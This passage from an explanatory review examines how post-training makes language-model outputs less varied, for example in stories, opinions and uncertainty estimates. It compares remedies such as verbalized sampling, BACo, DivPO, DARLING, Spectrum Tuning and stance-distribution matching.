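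The balance changes if the user can keep sampling. If 4% of the base model's replies are good, getting ten good ones would take about 250 attempts. If those ten were as varied as its replies in general, they would contain about eight different answers, compared with fewer than three from the assistant. The base model could therefore suit someone with a large budget and a reliable way to recognise good replies. For an ordinary user who reads a few replies, the assistant offers more usable variety.

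Shypula and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since training made working programs much more common but also more alike. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error, and two programs as duplicates if they always produced the same output. Models with any kind of post-training produced more valid, distinct programs than the base models did, and reinforcement learning beat SFT by 2.5 standard deviations. But when the team compared only valid programs, models trained with reinforcement learning scored 3.1 standard deviations below the SFT models for diversity.

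They found a similar advantage for preference training on 100 story prompts, where GPT-4.1 mini rated both quality and similarity. This result is less certain, because the judge may give low scores to the kind of unusual writing that people called original in West and Potts's contests.

### When every sample agrees

One way to detect a model's errors is to ask it the same question several times. If it gives four different dates for the opening of a bridge, it is probably guessing, whereas an answer of 1931 every time seems more trustworthy. Researchers score the variation by grouping answers with the same meaning and calculating the entropy across the groups.

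A model that has lost variety may repeat a guess as consistently as a fact. Liu (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Tax* using TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. Liu's main rule grouped two answers together if they shared enough pairs of letters, and it put all ten answers to a question in one group for 40% of the questions. A rule based on embeddings did so for 79%.

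Researchers judge this kind of score by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A score that separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. When all ten answers to a question agree, the entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong. The AUROC on those questions is therefore always 0.5, so the test's main finding is how often they occur.

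Post-training appears to make unanimous answers much more common in some models. On 200 questions, all ten answers agreed 1% of the time for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% of the time for its post-trained version. But the rate was 5.5% for the post-trained Llama 3.2 3B and only 0.5% for a Tülu 3 model, so the problem depends heavily on how a model was built. Answer length may also matter. Raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the rate from 32% to 8% on 50 questions, but Liu also reports a rate of 33.5% at 200 tokens on a larger set.

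Similar answers may not be the only reason that disagreement failed to reveal errors. Over a set of 200 questions, including some where the answers differed, three versions of the method that used a classifier to compare meanings detected errors at about chance level, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.51.

The probabilities behind a single answer can contain information that repeated answers don't. In one series of models, the average entropy of the next token fell from 1.175 in the base model to 0.776 after DPO, equivalent to a fall from 3.2 plausible tokens to 2.2. So some uncertainty about wording remained even when whole answers rarely differed. On the TruthfulQA questions where all ten answers agreed, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60, better than chance but too weak to rely on.

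Token entropy worked better in mathematics. Qwen3-14B solved 84.4% of a set of GSM8K problems, and 93.2% of the half where its token entropy was lowest. But it solved 96.0% of the half with the shortest answers, so answer length was a better signal than token entropy here. A developer using any of these signals should first check, on questions with known answers, how often the model's wrong answers look certain.

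### People who write with models

Many people use a model to draft or polish text, so the model's lack of variety could spread to their writing. The most direct test of post-training's role is an essay experiment by Padmakumar and He, which Shypula and colleagues cite. People who wrote with the RLHF-trained model produced more similar essays than people who wrote with the base model. Both groups had AI help, so AI help in general can't explain the difference, but differences between the two models other than post-training might.

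*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) examined AI use on a larger scale by tracking how much the complexity of writing varied each month in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts, starting in 2018. In all three, variation declined after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

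These trends are weak evidence about the cause. Variation in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT was released. In local news it dropped abruptly at the release, when few journalists can have been using ChatGPT, and AI use didn't significantly predict later changes. AI use did predict later changes on Reddit, but the test allowed for delays of up to 20 months, so it had to estimate about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data. That makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

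The experiment by Sourati and colleagues is more convincing. They took texts written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish them. The variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the kind of text. The meaning hardly changed when measured with embeddings, although these can miss small shifts in emphasis or tone. The rewriting clearly caused the loss of variation, but the experiment compared original texts with polished ones, so it can't show whether a base model would have caused the same loss.

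The rewriting also removed clues about the authors. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, programs were on average six percentage points less accurate at identifying authors' personal characteristics from the rewritten texts. For example, the link between pronouns and extraversion weakened, though the link between negative words and neuroticism remained. A psychologist who screens texts for signs of illness loses useful information, but a job applicant may be glad to reveal less.

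De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who create things with AI. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), the conference version, reports an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations, with no sign that publication bias explains it. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a score from the AI-assisted group would exceed one from the unassisted group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. De Rooij and Biskjaer regard this effect as small in any one case but important when very many people use similar systems. The claim about widespread use is plausible, but it's an inference from the small effect rather than a measurement of society.

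These studies differ in whether they isolate post-training:

| Study | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| West and Potts | One base model and four post-trained versions | Post-training, including its chat format |
| Wang and colleagues; Liu on Qwen3-14B | A base model and its assistant | Post-training as a whole |
| Shypula and colleagues | Base, SFT and preference-trained models from the same families | Post-training, partly by stage |
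| Padmakumar and He | Writers helped by a base model or a tuned one | Post-training, if the models are otherwise alike |
| Jiang and colleagues; Mozo Quesada and colleagues | Many current models | Sameness from any cause |
| Sourati and colleagues | Writing before and after ChatGPT, or before and after polishing | AI use in general |
| De Rooij and Biskjaer | People creating with and without AI | AI use in general |

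AI use could make people's work more alike even if post-training removed no variety. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes the meta-analysis researchers comparing their results to fixation, people's tendency to stay close to an example they have seen. A single popular book of writing prompts could have a similar effect. To separate the two causes, researchers could randomly assign writers to work alone, with a base model, or with an assistant built on that model. The difference in variety between the two AI groups would show the effect of post-training, and the difference between the base-model group and the writers working alone would show the effect of sharing a source of suggestions.

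## Restoring variety

Someone who uses an assistant through a website can change only the prompt and sometimes the temperature. Someone who runs open models can also combine an assistant with its base model, and a developer can change the training.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature can add variety, but high values soon damage the text. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The two stories they print from the unmodified model are both about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4, one story is about a Dr. Amari and her sister, but the other breaks down into invented words and bits of computer code.

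This happens because temperature affects every token, even where only one makes sense. If the sensible next token has a probability of 99.9% and 50,000 absurd ones share the other 0.1% equally, a temperature of 1.4 raises the absurd tokens' combined share to about 14%. The model then continues from whatever it has written, so one absurd word makes the next more likely. Top-p sampling can cut off the absurd tokens, but it also removes unusual words that would have been fine.

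Lower temperatures are safer but do little to restore variety in preference-trained models. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) used a small trained model as a judge. Given a reference story and two others written from the same prompt, it chose the one with the more similar narrative, and it agreed with human raters 77% of the time. A model's *self-similarity* is how often the judge chooses another story by the same model over a story from a different source. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9% for the SFT version of Olmo 3 Instruct. It had little effect on the versions with further training, and changing top-p had no consistent effect on any version.

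### Asking for several answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a request for one joke brings out the most typical joke, while a request for several jokes with their probabilities brings out something closer to the range the model learned in pretraining. They call the second kind of request *verbalized sampling*. For the bear story, a user could write:

> Write five one-sentence outlines for a children's story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Give the probability, from 0 to 1, that you would normally write each one. Include only outlines with a probability below 0.1, and give each a different kind of ending.

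The user then rolls a die, rolls again on a six, and asks for the chosen story in full. The die is needed because a user who always takes the first outline may keep getting the same story, and assistants are poor at choosing at random. The limit of 0.1 steers the model away from the outlines it would usually produce. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower limits produced more variety. The request for different endings isn't part of the published method, but it specifies the kind of variety wanted here.

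Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared three kinds of request. The first number in each cell of the table is the average embedding distance between replies, as a percentage. The number in brackets is a human rating of variety, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
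| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

When variety is measured by embedding distance, asking for a list accounts for most of the gain, and for nearly 90% of it in jokes. Human raters saw almost no improvement in the variety of stories from a plain list, but they did see an improvement when the request included probabilities.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for every answer, or slightly worse. On simple questions with many answers, the researchers allowed up to 100 answers and measured the share of possible answers the model gave. Asking for probabilities as well raised this share from 92.4% to 93.8% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. A user who wants a list of African capitals can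 therefore leave the probabilities out, though they may be worth including for stories.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that both kinds of list lowered the quality of individual answers, though less in larger models. Asking for too many answers at once lowered it further, so they used five per request. Having the model reason before it wrote the list increased variety further and improved quality in the larger models.

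Another common approach is to show the model its earlier stories and ask for something different. In a demanding version by Thennal D K and Hatzel, each model saw all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and had to write one as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the judge still found the models' stories much closer to one another than to human stories. Because the judge only chose which of two stories was closer to a third, this test could have missed much of the improvement if all the models' stories had moved further apart while staying distinct from human ones.

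### Naming a perspective

A user who knows what kind of difference they want can ask for it directly. For example, a useful prompt might be "Argue for compulsory voting as a union organiser who worries that governments ignore people who don't vote", which gives the model a reason to argue from. A prompt that gives only the speaker's age, sex and home town may help much less, since Murthy and colleagues found that such labels did little to increase diversity.

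Changing the language the model reasons in can also help. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that varying the reasoning language across samples gave broader coverage of cultural knowledge and values.

Naming a perspective in the prompt restores variety only if prompts can still steer the model. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, one-sided training made models choose the same side regardless of the instructions in the prompt. Users can't fix this, but a developer may be able to with recognition training.

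### Combining an assistant with its base model

Wang and colleagues combine a base model and its assistant version to generate a single reply. A simple rule called a *router* determines which model generates each token. One such rule uses the base model whenever that model's most likely next token has a probability below some threshold, because several continuations are then plausible.

With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the two models might write a bear story together. After "The seal's name was", the base model's most likely name has a probability of 8%, so the base model supplies the next word. After "The bear walked down to the", the base model gives "beach" a probability of 90%, so the assistant supplies the next word. Raising the threshold means the base model supplies more of the words, which increases variety but lowers quality somewhat. The routers that worked best also based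 their choice on the type of word. For instance, they assigned words such as "and" and "if" to the assistant, which keeps the style coherent.

The method, BACo, improved variety and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest alternatives that need no training. This figure summarises trade-off curves for many pairs of measures, so it doesn't measure how many more good stories users got. Human raters also found an improvement. The tests used Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

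BACo requires running a base model alongside the assistant, and companies that sell access to an assistant rarely offer its base model. Some of the words also come from the base model, which has had no safety training, so anyone who offers BACo to the public should repeat the safety tests on the combined system.

### Separating entropy from the pull towards the starting model

A developer can stop preference training from exaggerating the majority's lead so strongly. Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning does this by giving the entropy part of the KL penalty a weight of its own, α:

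average reward + α × H(π) + β × Σ π(y) ln π₀(y)

If α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. The best solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) × exp( r(y)/α )

In the earlier example of raters who split 80/20 between two endings, raising α to 0.2 while keeping β at 0.1 reduces the million-to-one odds to 1,024 to 1. At α = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, matching the raters' split.

The formula also shows why developers can't simply set α to 1. A larger α weakens the starting model's influence, including its tendency to produce fluent text. If a garbled sentence is a million times less likely than a fluent one under the starting model, then at β = 0.1 and α = 1 it is only about four times less likely under the trained model, unless the reward model scores it lower.

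Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With α at twice β, the doctor stories had more varied names and family relationships, and far fewer non-words than DPO produced at a temperature of 1.4. This is because α acts like a temperature on whole replies, so the most probable replies stay the most probable. The quality of the text still fell a little. For example, in one printed story, someone called Brenden appears in the doctor's thoughts without explanation. The method also improved accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model had many attempts.

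### Rewarding unusual good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO formula but changes which replies it compares. In its method, DivPO, the model writes many replies to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The developer sets how close to the best score a reply must be to count as good, and how close to the worst to count as poor. DivPO then uses the rarest good reply as the preferred one and the most common poor reply as the rejected one.

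If a set of bear stories has scores from 2 to 10, the developer might count 8 or more as good and 4 or less as poor. A developer choosing by score alone would pair the story that scored 10 with the one that scored 2. With DivPO, the preferred story might instead be one that scored 8.3, because it is the only one in which the seal was a dream.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on requests for a random person's name, birthplace and job. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct called the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO raised the variety of these details by up to 30% over that model and by up to 46% over a model trained with ordinary DPO on fresh replies. The DivPO model's answers also scored higher for quality than the DPO model's. The paper's abstract reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity", but in one of the story tasks the model only had to list five keywords that a story might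 contain.

DARLING, the method introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, puts variety into the reward for reinforcement learning:

reward = quality × share of the other replies that differ from this one

Say the model writes eight bear stories, and in six of them the seal comes home with the bear. Each of those six differs from two of the seven others, so a quality score of 8 is multiplied by 2/7 and becomes 2.3. A story with a unique ending and a quality of 7 keeps its full 7. A unique but incoherent story with a quality of 1 still gets only 1, which is the advantage of multiplying the two scores.

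The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several methods, including GRPO with a reward for quality alone:

| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DivPO preserved more variety than GRPO but lost some quality, while DARLING had the highest quality and the most variety. In this model, DARLING mainly prevented a further loss of variety, since its result of 5.49 is barely above the starting value. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, DARLING raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26. It also improved results in competition mathematics, both on the first attempt and over many attempts.

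These variety scores may overstate DARLING's benefit, because its classifier for telling replies apart was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's. DARLING can also reward differences the user didn't want. In one example, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it names three different shops but adds a long justification each time. The researchers count its two recommendations of Bellroy as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ.

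Two methods from autumn 2026 aim to let users or developers control how varied a model's answers are. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different kinds of answer depending on a special token in the prompt. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, enables a model to produce variety on demand. It reports that the method also preserves variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Such controls would suit developers who want to keep variety available on request without changing the model's default behaviour.

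### Keeping the range learned in pretraining

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger assistants wrote less varied ones. The researchers collected stories beginning "Once upon a time" from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters and measured the entropy of features such as the main character's name, the setting and the plot structure.

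Their explanation is that larger models fit the fine-tuning data more closely, and that data covers a narrow range of subjects and plots. In their training runs, models that fitted the data better produced less varied output, and adding examples of the same kind reduced variety further.

One remedy, *annotation-anchored training*, separates what a reply is about from how well it is written. During pretraining, each document starts with a short description of its topic, field, events and characters. The fine-tuning examples also contain descriptions, but the developer leaves these out of the loss. The model therefore learns to write a good reply that fits a description, but isn't directly trained to prefer some descriptions over others. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes a description and then a story to match it.

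Models trained this way lost about a sixth as much variety as models given ordinary SFT. On the story test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed roughly 85% of the gap between an ordinary assistant and its base model. Springer and colleagues also report a better trade-off between variety and quality than with ordinary SFT.

The method requires annotated documents in pretraining, so most developers can't apply it to a model they already have. Later training may also undo its effect. The same weights produce the description and the story, so a reward model that gives higher scores to happy endings could train the model to produce descriptions with happy endings.

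A cheaper option is to change the SFT loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, blame the loss of variety on two problems: the model forgets what it learned in pretraining, and it neglects rare patterns in the new data. Their loss, TOFU, fits a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities to the data, so the model itself doesn't have to become so certain. It also multiplies each update by

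g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

where p is the model's probability for the correct token and γ is a setting. With γ = 2, a token that the model already predicts with 90% probability gets a weight of 0.03, while one at 20% gets 1.16. Training therefore spends less effort on what the model has already learned. Klypa and Cherednichenko report more variety with quality preserved across several model families. But TOFU can't supply variety that is missing from both the base model and the fine-tuning data.

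### Teaching the model to match a range of answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual single target answer with many answers from the same source. A training example might contain a description of a survey, followed by one person's answers in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers. It has little information about the person when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything people might say. It can then improve its later predictions by adjusting to the answers the person has already given.

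The training data came from more than 40 sources and included opinions, preferences, poems and random numbers. The base models came from three families. On held-out tasks, the trained models usually matched their base models and sometimes beat them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same in ten of 15 comparisons, rose in three and fell in two.

The main advantage of Spectrum-Tuned models over ordinary assistants is that they are less overconfident. When models based on Gemma 3 12B predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the assistant was right 40.4% of the time and the Spectrum-Tuned model 42.6%. But when the assistant was wrong, it gave almost no probability to other answers. Its loss was 4.10, compared with 1.36 for the Spectrum-Tuned model and 1.50 for the base model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 1.7%, 26% and 22% for the person's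 actual answer.

The same study suggests that assistants learn less from examples in a prompt. In 35 of 76 comparisons, ordinary post-training significantly reduced accuracy on tasks that require adapting to such examples, and it increased accuracy in seven. Someone who pastes in old emails and asks for a new one in the same style depends on this ability.

Spectrum Tuning doesn't use chat-style training data, so it produces a tool for simulating people or generating varied data, not a finished assistant. A developer who wants an assistant that can also do these things would have to combine Spectrum Tuning with ordinary post-training and check that its benefits remain.

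### Setting target shares for opinions

Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer decide how often each view should appear and penalise the model for departing from those shares. Their theoretical result is simple. If λ is the weight on this penalty, the best solution gives each view s a share of

p(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, with a = λ / (λ + β)

where q is the developer's target and p₀ is the share under ordinary RLHF. For example, take a model that opposes compulsory voting 99% of the time after RLHF, a target of 60%, and a β of 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the model opposes it 92% of the time, and with λ = 0.9 about 70%. The penalty changes only how often each view appears. Among replies that oppose compulsory voting, the better-written ones keep their advantage.

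*Stance-distribution matching* uses one judge model to find the prompts where a disagreement is relevant and another to rate the views in the replies. It then pools the ratings across those prompts and compares them with the target. Dierking and colleagues think this suits real use better than making the model vary its answer each time someone repeats a question. But a model could meet a 60/40 target by always opposing compulsory voting and always taking the other side on a different question. Everyone who asked about voting would then get the same view, so the developer should also check the ratings for individual questions.

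The evidence so far is preliminary. In two tests with a Llama 3 model, training made the model express the rewarded view more often on one cultural dimension while moving its views on another closer to their target. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability and how a developer should choose the targets.

### Can a prompt recover what training removed?

One objection to prompting is that training has changed the model's weights, and a prompt can't change them back. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the loss of variety is in the weights. Springer and colleagues found that assistants asked to brainstorm or to write several stories at once still produced much less variety than their base models.

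But a tendency learned in training can still depend on the prompt. In a test by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety, so much of the variety missing from replies to ordinary requests is still in the model. Some of the remaining third may not be worth recovering, since base models also write more bad replies.

The objection is stronger for steerability. A user who asks for the other side and doesn't get it has already tried the natural prompt.

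### If the base model already has a favourite

If the base model already tends towards certain answers, as Fortier and colleagues found for metaphors about time, restoring its range won't remove that tendency. This limits BACo, verbalized sampling and annotation-anchored training, which all draw on what the model learned in pretraining. The results of Springer and colleagues don't resolve this objection, because "Once upon a time" opens a storybook, not an assistant's reply.

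DivPO and DARLING can go beyond the base model's usual answers, but only by rewarding replies the model happens to write. If the model compares time to a sandwich once in a thousand attempts, a batch of eight replies has a 0.8% chance of containing that comparison, and a pool of 100 has about a 10% chance. Training on new data is more promising for answers the model almost never produces. Spectrum Tuning takes this approach, and so does *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), which continues pretraining on creative writing before it applies rewards for variety.

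### Deeper patterns in stories

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, argues that most remedies have passed only superficial tests, such as counts of different words and embedding distances. Five stories can have different heroes, settings and vocabulary and still all move from loneliness through a setback to a warm reunion, so the paper examines how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. Openings and emotional arcs both became more uniform, even in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data contains hidden signals in favour of certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies.

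This is a serious problem for DivPO and DARLING, because a model can earn a reward for variety by producing the easiest differences. DARLING's classifier is better than a word count, but it was trained on people's judgements of whether two replies differ. Readers may call two stories different because one has a seal and the other a dragon.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* partly addresses this by rewarding a set of stories for differing in genre, style, tone and names. Embedding distance also increased, although the researchers hadn't rewarded it. But they didn't reward differences in openings or emotional arcs, and a mystery and a romance can share the same arc. Wang and colleagues included plot structure and emotional flow in their tests of BACo, so their evidence for fiction is more relevant than most. Developers using any of these methods for fiction should have readers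 sort stories from before and after training by opening, arc and ending, and should keep at least one of those features out of the reward.

### Choosing a remedy

| Loss | Remedy with the best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A finished assistant keeps offering the same ideas | Ask for five answers with probabilities and choose one at random | Quality can fall, especially in smaller models |
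| An open assistant writes similar replies, and its base model is available | BACo | Needs two models and new safety tests |
| SFT narrows the range of subjects and plots | Annotation-anchored training | Requires changes to pretraining |
| Reinforcement learning makes good answers more alike | DARLING | Its reward and its main variety test use the same human labels |
| The model adapts poorly to examples of a person's views or style | Spectrum Tuning | Doesn't produce a finished assistant |
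| The model can't take a stated side on request | Recognition training | The training resembles the test |
| One view dominates by default on contested questions | Stance-distribution matching | Only preliminary tests |
| Stories share the same openings and emotional arcs | None is well established; BACo has some relevant evidence | Most tests don't measure these patterns |
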